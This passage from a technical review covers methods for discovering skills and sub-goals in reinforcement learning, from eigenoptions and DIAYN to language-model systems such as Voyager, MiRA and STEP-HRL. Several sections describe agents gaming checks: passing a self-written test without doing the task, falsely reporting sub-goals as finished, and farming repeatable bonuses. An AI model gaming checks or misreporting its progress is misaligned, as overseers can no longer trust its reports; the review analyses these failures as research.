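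Too few eigenoptions also made exploration worse, while a larger set greatly improved it. When the agent had to learn a route to a goal in the opposite corner, 64 options worked best. The designer therefore also has to choose the number of options.

Machado and colleagues also tried an approximate version on Atari games. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one option scored 28 points, close to the scores of the best algorithms of the time, without using the game's reward. But they found it by examining all 1,024 options, and an agent with no reward would have had no reason to prefer that one.

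The main practical obstacle is the size of the matrix, which has a row and a column for every state. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (Klissarov and Machado, 2023) replaces the matrix with a neural network that has several outputs. Training keeps each output similar across successive observations while keeping the outputs different from one another. Under ideal conditions, this recovers the eigenvectors. Because the stopping rule above needs very accurate value estimates, the paper instead has each option stop with probability 1/10 at every step.

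The method did well on images of a nine-room grid, a maze and a small Rubik's cube across 30 random seeds, even counting the steps it spent finding the options. Some of the methods it was compared with never received any reward. But an agent can only map the places it has visited. This difficulty did not show up in earlier experiments because they started the agent at random points throughout the environment, so it could map everything without having to find its way there. The usual solution is for the agent to work in rounds, exploring, learning options from its partial map, and using those options to explore further.

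### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Maps describe where the agent can go, but a robot may also need to learn different ways of moving. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) presents DIAYN, which trains a fixed number of skills to be as easy as possible to tell apart. Each skill is the worker's policy with a particular code z as its goal.

1. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a code z at random and keeps it until the end.
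2. The worker acts according to π(a | s, z).
3. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from each state which code is in force.
4. The worker earns a reward when the discriminator assigns a high probability to the right code, and the discriminator trains on the states the worker visited.

The reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives to the true code and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With ten equally likely skills, a state from which the discriminator is 90% sure of the right one earns ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. A state that gives no clue earns ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.

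This reward comes from an objective based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Eysenbach and colleagues maximise

I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S)

The first term is the information that states carry about the skill. The second, an entropy, measures how unpredictable the actions are across all skills. The third subtracts information that the actions carry beyond the state, because an observer can't see how hard a robot grips a cup that doesn't move. The sum simplifies to

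H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z]

H[Z] is largest when all skills are equally likely, so DIAYN keeps their probabilities equal. An older method that learned how often to use each skill soon used only a handful. H[Z | S] is the uncertainty about the skill once the state is known, and the reward above lowers it. The last term increases as each skill's actions become more random.

Without any task reward, DIAYN taught a simulated two-legged "cheetah" to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk in many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a manager to pick a skill every 100 steps, and the four-legged robot learned to visit five waypoints in order. Flat agents did poorly on this task. In another test, a network that started from the best skill learned a task faster than an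 untrained network, but the comparison did not count the earlier training needed to learn the skills.

Skills can be easy to tell apart yet differ only in trivial ways. Suppose the household robot learns to hold its elbow at ten slightly different angles. The discriminator can identify the skill from the angle with certainty, so every step earns the maximum reward of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Ten skills that each took the robot to a different room would earn no more. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishable skills are "not necessarily diverse in a semantically meaningful way", and they offer two remedies.

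The random action in the last term of the objective is one thing that pushes skills apart. If random motor commands shake the elbow by five degrees, skills one degree apart become hard to tell apart, so they have to move further apart to remain distinguishable. This works very well on a grid, where Eysenbach and colleagues show that two skills that split the grid in half come close to the optimum. But random moves on a grid carry the agent from place to place, while random motor commands mostly shake a robot's joints. Ten elbow angles spaced 20 degrees apart would still be distinguishable, so the robot could have ten different skills without leaving the kitchen.

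The other remedy is to limit the discriminator's input. If the input is only the position of the robot's body, differences in elbow angle earn no reward, and the skills have to move the robot to different places. This improved results on the waypoint task. It works because the designer has already decided that position matters.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DIAYN tends to keep two skills from visiting the same state, which is a problem if several useful skills start at the sink. The paper suggests adding a task reward, a curiosity bonus or more structure to the code z. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) analyses a conflict between rewards of this type and exploration. This can happen when the discriminator has no experience of a new room, so its estimate there may be no better than chance. The worker then earns about zero for going in and 2.30 for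 staying where the discriminator already recognises its skill.

### Goals reached sometimes but not always

Eigenoptions and DIAYN don't account for what the agent can currently learn. An agent learns little more from goals it always reaches, and it gets no reward to learn from when it never reaches a goal. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduces Goal GAN, a method that trains the agent on goals its current policy reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. Results were much the same with any lower limit up to 25% and any upper limit above 75%.

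The harder part is finding such goals, because they change as the agent improves. Goal GAN adapts a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks best known for producing realistic images:

1. A generator proposes new goals. These make up two-thirds of the training set, and the rest are old goals that stop the agent from forgetting what it has learned.
2. The agent practises the goals, with a reward of 1 for reaching one and 0 otherwise.
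3. The system calculates the success rate for each goal and labels it as inside or outside the 10–90% range.
4. A discriminator learns to recognise goals inside the range, and the generator learns to propose goals that the discriminator accepts.

If the first proposed goals were random, nearly all would be too hard. Florensa and colleagues therefore first let the untrained agent move about, then train the generator on the places it happens to reach.

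Goal GAN was tested on a four-legged robot that had to reach any position in an open area or a U-shaped maze. The robot learned faster than agents trained on goals drawn evenly from the whole space, which spent most of their time on goals they couldn't reach. A version that ignored the difficulty labels also learned more slowly, so the labels contributed to the faster learning. In a maze with several branching paths, a simple point-like agent went from reaching 1.4% of the possible goals to 98% in 100 rounds. However, only about 20% of the goals the generator produced for the robot were in the target range.

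The labels can also be wrong. If the agent tries a goal four times and its true success rate is 30%, it fails all four times in 24% of cases, and the goal looks too hard. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of Goal GAN that gets its labels from a network trained to predict success, so that attempts at one goal also inform the estimates for similar ones. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, mentions another approach, which is to compare the estimates of several value functions. These estimates are usually similar for goals that are very easy or very hard, so disagreement suggests intermediate difficulty.

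A more basic problem is that a goal can stay at intermediate difficulty forever. If the household robot's goal is to toss a coin and get heads, it will succeed half the time however long it practises, so the goal will always stay in the range. Florensa and colleagues rule this out by assuming that if the agent can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. That won't always be true in a house with people, pets and slippery plates.

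### Learning progress

Learning progress avoids the coin problem, at least in principle, because it measures the change in the success rate rather than the rate itself. Much of the work on it comes from Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Cédric Colas and their colleagues, many of them at the French research institute Inria. Their research on autotelic agents is inspired by human curiosity. Experiments suggest that people who are free to choose what to practise also track their own progress.

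Ideally, the agent would choose a goal based on how much it would improve by practising that goal from now on. It can't measure future improvement, so it uses its recent improvement as an estimate. Suppose the household robot has three goals and chooses each in proportion to the recent change in its success rate on that goal.

| Goal | Earlier success | Success now | Change | Share of practice | Share with 20% random choice |
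|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a plate on the rack | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 5% | 10% |
| Open the dishwasher | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 95% | 83% |
| Run a full load | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 7% |

The changes add up to 0.21, so opening the dishwasher gets 0.20/0.21, or about 95% of the practice. That seems sensible for now, but the robot never attempts a full load again, so its estimate for that goal stays at zero even after it has learned to open the dishwasher and could perhaps succeed. The rule also fails at the start, when every change is zero and there are no proportions to follow.

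Choosing some goals at random fixes both problems. If the robot picks a goal at random 20% of the time, the full-load goal gets about 67 of the next 1,000 attempts. If the robot's real chance of success at that goal has risen to 1 in 50, it has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once. A success raises the measured change above zero, so the robot practices the goal more.

Many systems use the absolute value of the change, so the agent also practices goals whose success rate is falling. If the robot's success rate with plates drops from 0.95 to 0.75 while it is learning about the dishwasher, it gives plates as much weight as a goal whose success rate has risen by 0.20.

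Learning progress typically fails because of noise. The robot makes no real progress on the coin goal, but it has to estimate its progress from its results. If it compares its last ten tosses with the ten before, the two success rates typically differ by about 0.2 by chance, which makes the coin look as promising as the dishwasher. With 1,000 tosses in each group, the typical difference falls to about 0.02, but few agents can make 2,000 attempts at every goal.

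Researchers have usually dealt with this by grouping goals. In 2013, Baranes and Oudeyer divided a continuous goal space into regions and tracked progress in each. Florensa and colleagues adapted that method for their experiments and found that it explored more slowly than Goal GAN because it favoured areas it had already divided finely. In other systems, an expert defines the groups in advance. Both approaches assume that goals within a group are alike and that practising one group doesn't help with another.

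### MAGELLAN: predicting progress across 25,000 goals

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, replace fixed groups with a language model's sense of which goals are similar. Their agent is a small model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters, which learns by reinforcement learning to act in a text-based world. A second copy of the model learns to predict how likely the agent is to succeed at any given goal. It works as follows:

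1. The copy reads a description of the goal and turns it into a list of numbers. A small network converts these into C(g), the predicted probability of success.
2. Both parts train on the outcomes of the latest 5,000 episodes, with more weight on recent ones.
3. The system keeps the last 100 versions of this predictor. It estimates progress by running the newest and the oldest on the same goal and taking the difference, |C_new(g) − C_old(g)|.
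4. The agent chooses goals in proportion to this estimate. It starts with purely random choices, and the random share falls to 20%.

When the agent starts succeeding at growing carrots, its predicted success at growing tomatoes also rises, because the model represents the two goals similarly. The model can therefore predict progress on a goal the agent hasn't tried.

The test environment, Little-Zoo, contains furniture, seeds, water and baby animals. A goal consists of an instruction, such as "grow lion", and the objects present. To grow a lion, the agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a baby herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to the baby lion, which takes at least ten actions. Without water, the goal is impossible. The full environment has about 19.5 million goals, of which 92% are impossible. Choosing among them at random would have taken too long to find anything useful, so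 Gaven and colleagues drew a smaller set. In that set, 80% of the goals were impossible, 16% involved grasping an object, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore.

They compared MAGELLAN with several other ways of choosing goals:

- Uniform choice gives every goal the same chance.
- Online-ALP measures progress separately for each goal, using only the attempts made in training. ALP stands for absolute learning progress.
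- EK-Online-ALP does the same for five groups that an expert has defined, one of which holds all the impossible goals.
- Eval-ALP and EK-Eval-ALP stop training regularly to test the agent on individual goals or on groups.

The testing methods are accurate but require many extra tests. EK-Eval-ALP ran 2,048 tests per group after every 1,000 training episodes, or about ten tests per training episode in total. MAGELLAN estimated the agent's ability about as accurately as the methods with expert groups, without any extra tests. This held for sets of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals.

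In the main experiment, agents trained for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals, with eight random seeds per method. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in all four categories of possible goals. Online-ALP tended to get stuck on one type of goal and never mastered the carnivore goals. EK-Online-ALP learned faster than MAGELLAN, and much of the difference comes from how the two methods pick goals at random. Once only 20% of choices are random, MAGELLAN randomly picks a carnivore goal about once in 5,000 episodes, because such goals are rare. EK-Online-ALP picks a random group first, so it randomly picks a carnivore goal about once in 25 episodes.

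Gaven and colleagues also tested whether each method could predict success on goals that weren't in the training set. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type of unseen goal | MAGELLAN | Online-ALP | EK-Online-ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
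| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Online-ALP predicts zero success on any goal it hasn't tried. This is correct for new carnivore goals only because its agents never learned to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN and the expert groups both overestimated the agent's success on these goals.

In a final test, the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones at ten points during training. When the agent was learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals, and the agent kept improving about as fast as with expert groups. When the agent was making no progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had nothing to carry over, and the agent found the next useful goals sooner with expert groups.

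The predictor must be able to change how the language model represents goals. When Gaven and colleagues froze that representation, the agent got no further than growing plants. When the predictor and the agent shared the same trainable parts, the agent reached goals involving herbivores, but the predictor grouped goals involving carnivores with the impossible ones. That mistake is hard to undo because a goal that seems impossible shows no progress, so the agent practices it only when it is chosen at random.

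MAGELLAN is good evidence that a language model can make learning progress a practical way to choose among a large set of goals. However, Gaven and colleagues supplied all 25,000 goals rather than having MAGELLAN invent them. They also used a very small model in a world with simple, fixed rules, and they advise against generalising the results to open-ended learning in the real world.

### Stand-ins for what is worth doing

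All four rules use something a program can measure as a substitute for whether a task is worth doing. Suppose the family is away for a month and the robot can practise getting to the cellar door, holding its arm at ten different angles, balancing a spoon on its end, or loading the dishwasher, which it has never managed. A bottleneck method would choose the cellar door. The arm angles would earn DIAYN's maximum reward. If success with the spoon had risen from 30% to 50%, Goal GAN and learning progress would choose the spoon. None of the rules would favour the dishwasher, although it may be the only one of the four tasks the family cares about.

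The designer's judgement also enters through decisions about what counts as a state, what the discriminator can see, and which goals are on the list. Agents did better when DIAYN's discriminator saw only the robot's position, or when an expert put all the impossible goals in one group, because in each case a person had already decided part of what mattered. A designer can leave some of these decisions to a language model that judges which goals are interesting, but the model's judgement then stands in for the designer's.

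These measures can still be useful when the real task comes later. A robot that can reach every room and open every door has a head start on most household jobs. But the measures don't depend on whether a skill is useful. The robot would get the same score for reaching the cellar door if the cellar were empty, and its progress at balancing a spoon on its end would count as much if nobody needed that done.

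## Taking sub-goals from pretrained models

A robot that has never loaded a dishwasher has received no reward showing that the task is worthwhile. Recordings of people doing it provide that evidence, and written instructions break the job into steps. A pretrained model is a network that has learned from data like this before it is given a task, so it may already contain useful sub-goals. Researchers can look for them in the network's internal activity, or ask a language model to write them in words or code.

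### Sub-goals inside a network that predicts actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) searched a network's internal activity. They started from the problem that language models trained by reinforcement learning usually explore by varying one word fragment or action at a time, so they seldom earn a reward that requires many correct choices.

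The researchers built two navigation tasks with the same structure. In the first, an agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls, and has 100 steps to visit certain colours in a set order. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot does the same in a 4 × 4 arena with four colours, controlling its eight joints for up to 500 steps. The only reward is 1 for completing the whole sequence.

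The training data are recordings of expert agents, with no rewards and no labels for where the expert is heading. In the grid, a sub-goal is a pair of colours, and each recording chains three pairs. The test task chains six, and none of its transitions between pairs appear in the recordings. The robot visits three colours in its recordings and four in its test, where the transitions are again all new.

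A network learns to predict the expert's next action from everything observed so far. Knowing the expert's sub-goal makes this easier, so training should encourage the network to represent the sub-goal even though it isn't trained to output it. To test this, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the sub-goal from the network's activations (the numbers passed between its layers). In the grid, the probe's accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four sub-goals. Some errors are unavoidable, because the first steps towards a red cell may also be the first steps towards a green one.

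A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses this information, so Kobayashi and colleagues also tried to steer it. They changed the activations e in a middle layer by

e ← e + Ue

where U is a matrix trained for one particular sub-goal, while the network's own weights stay fixed. When they switched on the right matrices in the right order, the network completed the new, longer sequences at a high rate. Steering worked best near the middle of the network, probably because the later layers are needed to turn a sub-goal into individual actions.

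### Learning when to change the steering

So far, people had supplied the sub-goal labels and the moments to switch. Kobayashi and colleagues removed both with a second network, the metacontroller, which learns from the recordings as follows:

1. An encoder reads the first network's activity over the whole recording, including the future, and proposes a code z̃ₜ of eight numbers at each step.
2. A switch, which has access only to the past, outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1. This sets how much of the new proposal to use: zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁.
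3. A decoder turns zₜ into the steering matrix Uₜ.
4. The encoder, switch and decoder train together to improve the first network's predictions of the recorded actions, with a penalty when the proposed codes differ from standard random noise. The first network itself doesn't change.

The penalty helps to explain why the codes last. When βₜ is near 0, the agent keeps its old code, so the unused proposal can be pure noise, which incurs no penalty. When βₜ is near 1, the proposal has to carry information, which does incur the penalty. The agent therefore keeps the penalty low by switching to a new code only when the expert's sub-goal changes. After training, βₜ stayed near 0 and jumped to about 1 almost exactly at those moments. Training included no direct penalty on switching, such as the deliberation cost that Harb and colleagues used to lengthen options.

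This worked only if the first network stayed frozen. When both networks trained together, the switch usually fired only once, at the start of the recording.

The codes transfer to new situations, but not very reliably. Forcing a code for "go to blue" at step 30 raised the robot's rate of reaching its target from 23% to 36%. On a transition that never occurs in the recordings, a code raised success from 10% to 24%. These codes came from random trials in which the robot happened to reach the right colour, so some may have been poor examples.

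### Reinforcement learning over the codes

The last stage, which Kobayashi and colleagues call internal RL, replaces the encoder with a policy that doesn't need information from the future. This policy is the manager, and it acts by choosing a code. The frozen network is the worker and acts under that code until the switch passes a threshold, so the switch serves as a learned termination condition. Only the manager learns at this stage, from the task reward.

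Choosing single actions at random from the pretrained network completes the test task about once in a million attempts. Suppose instead that a manager picks one of four sub-goals at random, six times in a row, and the worker always reaches them. The manager would get the order right once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts, or about 244 times as often.

The paper presents its results as learning curves from 30 runs per method. Internal RL reached a high success rate on both tasks, while four alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

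- GRPO applied directly to the pretrained network's actions;
- CompILE, an older hierarchical method that also learns from unlabelled recordings;
- internal RL with a metacontroller that changes its code at every step;
- internal RL with a metacontroller trained together with the first network.

The robot's curves show success relative to the expert, which succeeded on only 70% of attempts at the test task, so a score of 1 means 70% success.

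The version that changes its code at every step is the most informative comparison. It began with a high success rate, so it could explore, but reinforcement learning didn't improve it. The learning method gives every decision in an attempt the same credit, so the agent needs fewer attempts to identify the useful decisions when each attempt has about six than when it has dozens. In 2019, Nachum and colleagues attributed the benefits of hierarchy mainly to exploration, but in this experiment longer-lasting decisions also seem to help the agent learn from its successes.

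The test is still favourable to the method. The experts in the recordings had already pursued every sub-goal in the test, so the agent only had to find a new order. Recordings of people clearing tables might yield "carry a plate to the sink", but the method has no obvious way to find a sub-goal that nobody in the recordings pursued. The metacontroller also needs clean demonstrations, and the researchers removed the random variation from the experts' actions before training it. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the best reinforcement learning results, including the strength of the penalty on codes, so the task reward had some influence on the agent's codes.

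The networks were also small and trained from scratch on these tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest reasoning in language models as a next step but didn't test it. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that standard steering, which adds the same vector to a language model's activations at every step, is poorly suited to multi-step reasoning because the best direction changes from one phase to the next. This is a reason to think that a switch would be useful there.

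### Asking for sub-goals in words or code

Language models, such as the one in HiPER, can write sub-goals that people can read, whereas a person can interpret a code of eight numbers only after someone runs it and watches what the agent does.

An influential early example is Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making things. The language model GPT-4 gets a description of the agent's inventory, surroundings and past tasks, and proposes the next task, such as making a stone pickaxe. It then writes a short program to carry out the task. If the program works, Voyager stores it in a library where later programs can call it. The library serves as a set of options, but Voyager doesn't use reinforcement learning or change GPT-4's weights.

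A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the agent has completed the task and explains what went wrong if it hasn't. Without this check, the agent found 73% fewer distinct items. It found 93% fewer when it was given tasks in random order instead of the ones GPT-4 proposed. When proposing tasks, GPT-4 sometimes named items that don't exist in the game, such as a copper sword. The checker sometimes failed to recognise that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had killed a spider.

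Language models can also help identify goals worth practising. An agent that chooses goals by learning progress alone can keep practising trivial variations, such as carrying two cups, then three, then four. OMNI (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) combines learning progress with a language model's assessment of which tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do. MAGELLAN uses a language model only to predict where the agent will improve.

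OMNI chooses from existing tasks. Its 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, has a language model write new ones as code. The code defines a simulated world, a reward function and a test of success. A model then compares the proposed task with similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting. A robot learns the accepted tasks by reinforcement learning. Because a language model writes both the task and its test, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and the robot could then pass the test without doing the described task.

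MaestroMotif, by Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2025), leaves the list of skills to a person. Its setting is NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, and the designer describes each skill in a sentence, such as exploring a level or finding the way down. The system builds the rest in four stages:

1. A language model compares pairs of game messages and picks the one that fits the skill better. Another network learns a reward function from these preferences.
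2. The language model writes code for when each skill may start and when it must stop, the same roles as an option's initiation set and termination condition.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the skills on the learned rewards.
4. For a new task, the language model writes a program that chooses among the trained skills, with no further training.

The language model never has to choose individual moves, which suits a game where a single skill can take many steps. But a designer who leaves out an important skill can't expect the program in the final stage to make up for it.

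### Picking a decomposition by its results

A language model can usually generate several sets of sub-goals for the same task. SKILL-LR, the system in Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026), trains an agent with each set and keeps the set whose agent earns the highest average return.

They tried this on DoorKey, a small grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The agent did better with three sub-goals (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) than with the single instruction "go to goal" or with five sub-goals, which added walking to the key and to the door. Choi and colleagues had also found that extra sub-goals can make an agent perform worse.

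Choosing sub-goals this way requires a clear reward for the overall task. If none of the trained agents reached the goal square, every proposal would score zero and SKILL-LR couldn't compare them. That doesn't happen in DoorKey, because even an agent trained by PPO on the task reward alone eventually learns the task. An instruction to "make the house nicer" provides no return to compare. If a model scored the results instead, SKILL-LR would keep the sub-goals that led to the highest scores, which might not be the ones that most improved the house.

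With the sub-goals fixed, SKILL-LR uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, to decide at each step which sub-goal is active. A language model writes several reward functions that depend on the active sub-goal, and selects one after testing them in the environment. Finally, a recurrent network F learns to predict the total return, and the agent's reward at each step is the change in that prediction:

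r̂ₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ₊₁) − F(zₜ)

Here zₜ describes the current step in terms of the chosen reward function. If picking up the key raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 0.3 for that step, long before it reaches the goal.

On DoorKey, SKILL-LR reached near-perfect success sooner than PPO and three methods that spread the final reward over earlier steps. One of those three was a version of SKILL-LR that scored each step against the whole task, so conditioning the reward on the active sub-goal probably helped. In some cases, though, the methods aimed only at the final task ended with returns about 5% higher.

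The evidence from a harder task with two locked doors is weaker. Only SKILL-LR and PPO trained successfully in all three runs. The other methods' return predictors broke down numerically in most or all of their runs, so the results are little evidence of how useful their rewards would be in a stable implementation. A fair account of the training required would also include the agents trained just to compare decompositions.

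### Sub-goals for web agents

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding et al., 2026) applies written sub-goals to longer tasks on websites. Its benchmark, WebArena-Lite, has 165 tasks involving shopping, maps, forums and software projects. Without explicit sub-goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through the task in 48% of attempts, often repeating the same actions.

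Their system has Gemini 2.5 Pro write a checklist of sub-goals for each task. For "open the first item on my to-do list in GitLab", the sub-goals are to log in, go to the to-do page, review the list and open the first item. At each step, the agent reviews its actions and screenshots, marks the sub-goals it has finished and plans the next move. After it finishes the first two, its progress is [1, 1, 0, 0].

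The checklist raised the success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%, or about 15 more tasks, and the share of attempts that got stuck fell to 40%. But the share that stopped with a wrong result rose from 9.5% to 12.0%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent reaching the end of more attempts.

They also use sub-goals in training, with a method called MiRA. The first step is to turn completed sub-goals into a smooth measure of progress. Suppose an attempt with three sub-goals completes the first at step 2 and the second at step 4, and ends successfully at step 9. Progress is then 0.33 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4, and rises steadily to 1 at step 9. A network P learns to predict these values, and the agent earns an extra reward for each step:

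α [P(sₜ₊₁) − P(sₜ)]

where α sets the size of the bonus. If the agent goes back and forth between two pages, the gains and losses cancel. Ignoring discounting, the extra reward over a whole attempt can't exceed α, because P stays between 0 and 1. A fixed bonus for every completed sub-goal wouldn't have this protection, and an agent could collect it repeatedly by undoing and redoing the same step.

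The 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 reached 43.0% success with MiRA, compared with 30.9% after imitation training alone and 35.1% with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method. Without the progress network, MiRA levelled off at about 35%, so most of its lead over WebRL seems to come from the sub-goals. One remaining problem, according to Wang and colleagues, is that sub-goals can't help an agent that never completes the first one.

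### Checking whether the agent reached a sub-goal

HIRO can measure how far its robot is from a sub-goal, but a sentence such as "review the list" has no built-in distance, so the system needs a separate judgement about whether the agent has done it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward design and other parts of training, divides the sources of such judgements into fixed rules, models trained on labelled data, and general language models used as judges. Agents with written or learned sub-goals use all three, and some let the worker judge itself.

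Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this last kind, STEP-HRL, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*. With every action, the worker outputs whether its sub-goal is finished. The manager then chooses the next sub-goal from the original instruction, a list of finished sub-goals, a short summary of the latest one and the current observation. Neither level reads the full history, which keeps the model's input short.

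| System | Form of sub-goal | What decides that it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Internal RL | eight-number code | a switch learned from recordings |
| Voyager | sentence and program | a separate call to GPT-4 |
| OMNI-EPIC | simulated task in code | a test written by a language model |
| MaestroMotif | skill described by a person | stopping code written by a language model |
| SKILL-LR | short phrase | CLIP, from the image on the screen |
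| MiRA | sentence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the agent's history |
| STEP-HRL | sentence | the worker itself |

STEP-HRL works well on familiar kinds of task. Using the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it succeeded on 97.0% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 74.8% for GLIDER, an earlier hierarchical method. But Zhen and colleagues warn that the worker may declare a sub-goal finished too early or too late. Such errors can bias the value estimates and cause a mismatch between the manager's plan and what the worker has done.

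Suppose the household robot reports that the dishwasher is open when the door is still latched. The manager marks "open the dishwasher" as done and tells the robot to load a plate, and the robot fails. The value estimate for loading plates then falls, while the estimate for opening the door stays high. A false report, unlike HAC's relabelling, makes the records untrue, because it keeps the original sub-goal and adds a success that never happened.

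False reports of success do the most damage early in training, when real successes are rare. Suppose a checker recognises every real success but also accepts 10% of failures. If the worker succeeds 2% of the time, the checker accepts 11.8% of attempts (2% + 9.8%), and 83% of the accepted attempts are failures. Once the worker succeeds half the time, that share falls to 9%. A worker that learns from the early reports may get better at passing the check without achieving the sub-goal, and never reach the higher success rate.

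MiRA shows something similar at the end of a task. Attempts that stopped with a wrong result rose to about 31%, even as fewer got stuck. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. Training strongly rewards successful endings, which encourages the agent to stop even when its confidence is low. The model that judges success also tends to check whether the agent reached the right page, but not the answer it gave.

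Even when each sub-goal is reported accurately, completing them all doesn't guarantee that the task is done. In a validation set, Wang and colleagues found that 21% of attempts that completed every sub-goal still failed the task. Of the successful attempts, 40% had skipped at least one sub-goal, sometimes because the agent found another route. The share of sub-goals completed was a better guide. When a successful attempt was compared with a failed one, the successful attempt had completed a larger share about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. This supports using sub-goals to measure progress, as MiRA does, but not as a strict requirement for success.

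Rules that read the environment's true state are the most dependable checks when available, but they can also be wrong. SKILL-LR used such rules to label images for CLIP, and one rule assigned the sub-goal of fetching the key whenever the agent wasn't holding it. When the agent dropped the key after opening the door, the rule still assigned that sub-goal even though the agent no longer needed the key, while CLIP correctly chose "go to goal".

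The wording of a sub-goal also affects how well a checker can verify it. In the GitLab example, the agent marked "review the list" as complete because it had listed the items in its own reasoning. Nothing on the website had changed, so the checker could rely only on the agent's account. A sub-goal such as "record the title of the first item" would let a program compare the agent's answer with the page.

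## Measuring whether sub-goals are new

Suppose the family comes home after a month and finds a log of 500 sub-goals, all of which the robot reached. They might be 500 different accomplishments or just variations on carrying a cup across the kitchen.

Whether a sub-goal is new depends partly on how the builder describes it. Taking a red cup to the sink is new after taking a blue one if the description includes colour, but not if it includes only the object and the place. It also depends on the record of earlier goals. Şimşek and Barto cleared their visit counts at the start of each episode, which suited their search for doorways, but a household robot that cleared its counts every morning would treat a familiar kitchen as new each day. Finally, it depends on the observer, since a robot may fold a napkin into a swan for the first time when its owner has already seen it done.

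### Counts and distances

The simplest measure uses a visit count n, as in Şimşek and Barto's 1/√n, but it works only if goals repeat exactly, and camera images almost never do. Smoothed counts can get around this by spreading each visit over similar states, but *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports little success in scaling up the versions that existed then.

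Another measure is the average distance from a new goal to the k nearest earlier ones, which *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) gives as a standard definition of novelty. Suppose the robot has already been to the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), in metres, and k is 2. A trip to (4, 0) has a novelty of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, while a trip to (0.5, 0) has a novelty of 0.5. The units affect the result. If a goal also includes an arm angle, turning the arm by one radian counts as much as moving one metre, but the same turn measured in degrees counts as much as moving about 57 metres.

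Measuring novelty by distance also requires a long record of past goals. If an agent compares new goals only with its current ones, it can move from the kitchen to the hall and back, and each move will look new.

### How evenly an agent spreads its choices

Entropy measures how evenly an agent divides its choices among goals:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of choices that went to goal i. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* to compare people with language models in a game with six goals and blocks of 24 choices. Suppose that in one block, agent A picks each goal four times, while agent B picks one goal 19 times and the others once each.

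| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goals tried | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Entropy | 1.79 | 0.85 |
| Effective number of goals | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Share of the commonest goal | 17% | 79% |

The agents look identical if we count only how many goals each one tried. For agent B, the most common goal contributes 0.185 to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.132, for a total of 0.85. The effective number of goals, which is e raised to the entropy, is easier to interpret. For agent B it is about 2.3, so the agent's choices are about as varied as if it had divided them equally among two or three goals.

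The effective number can mislead when reported without the share of the most common goal. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for metaphors about time. Of the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. The effective number was 1.86, which on its own could suggest two equally popular ideas.

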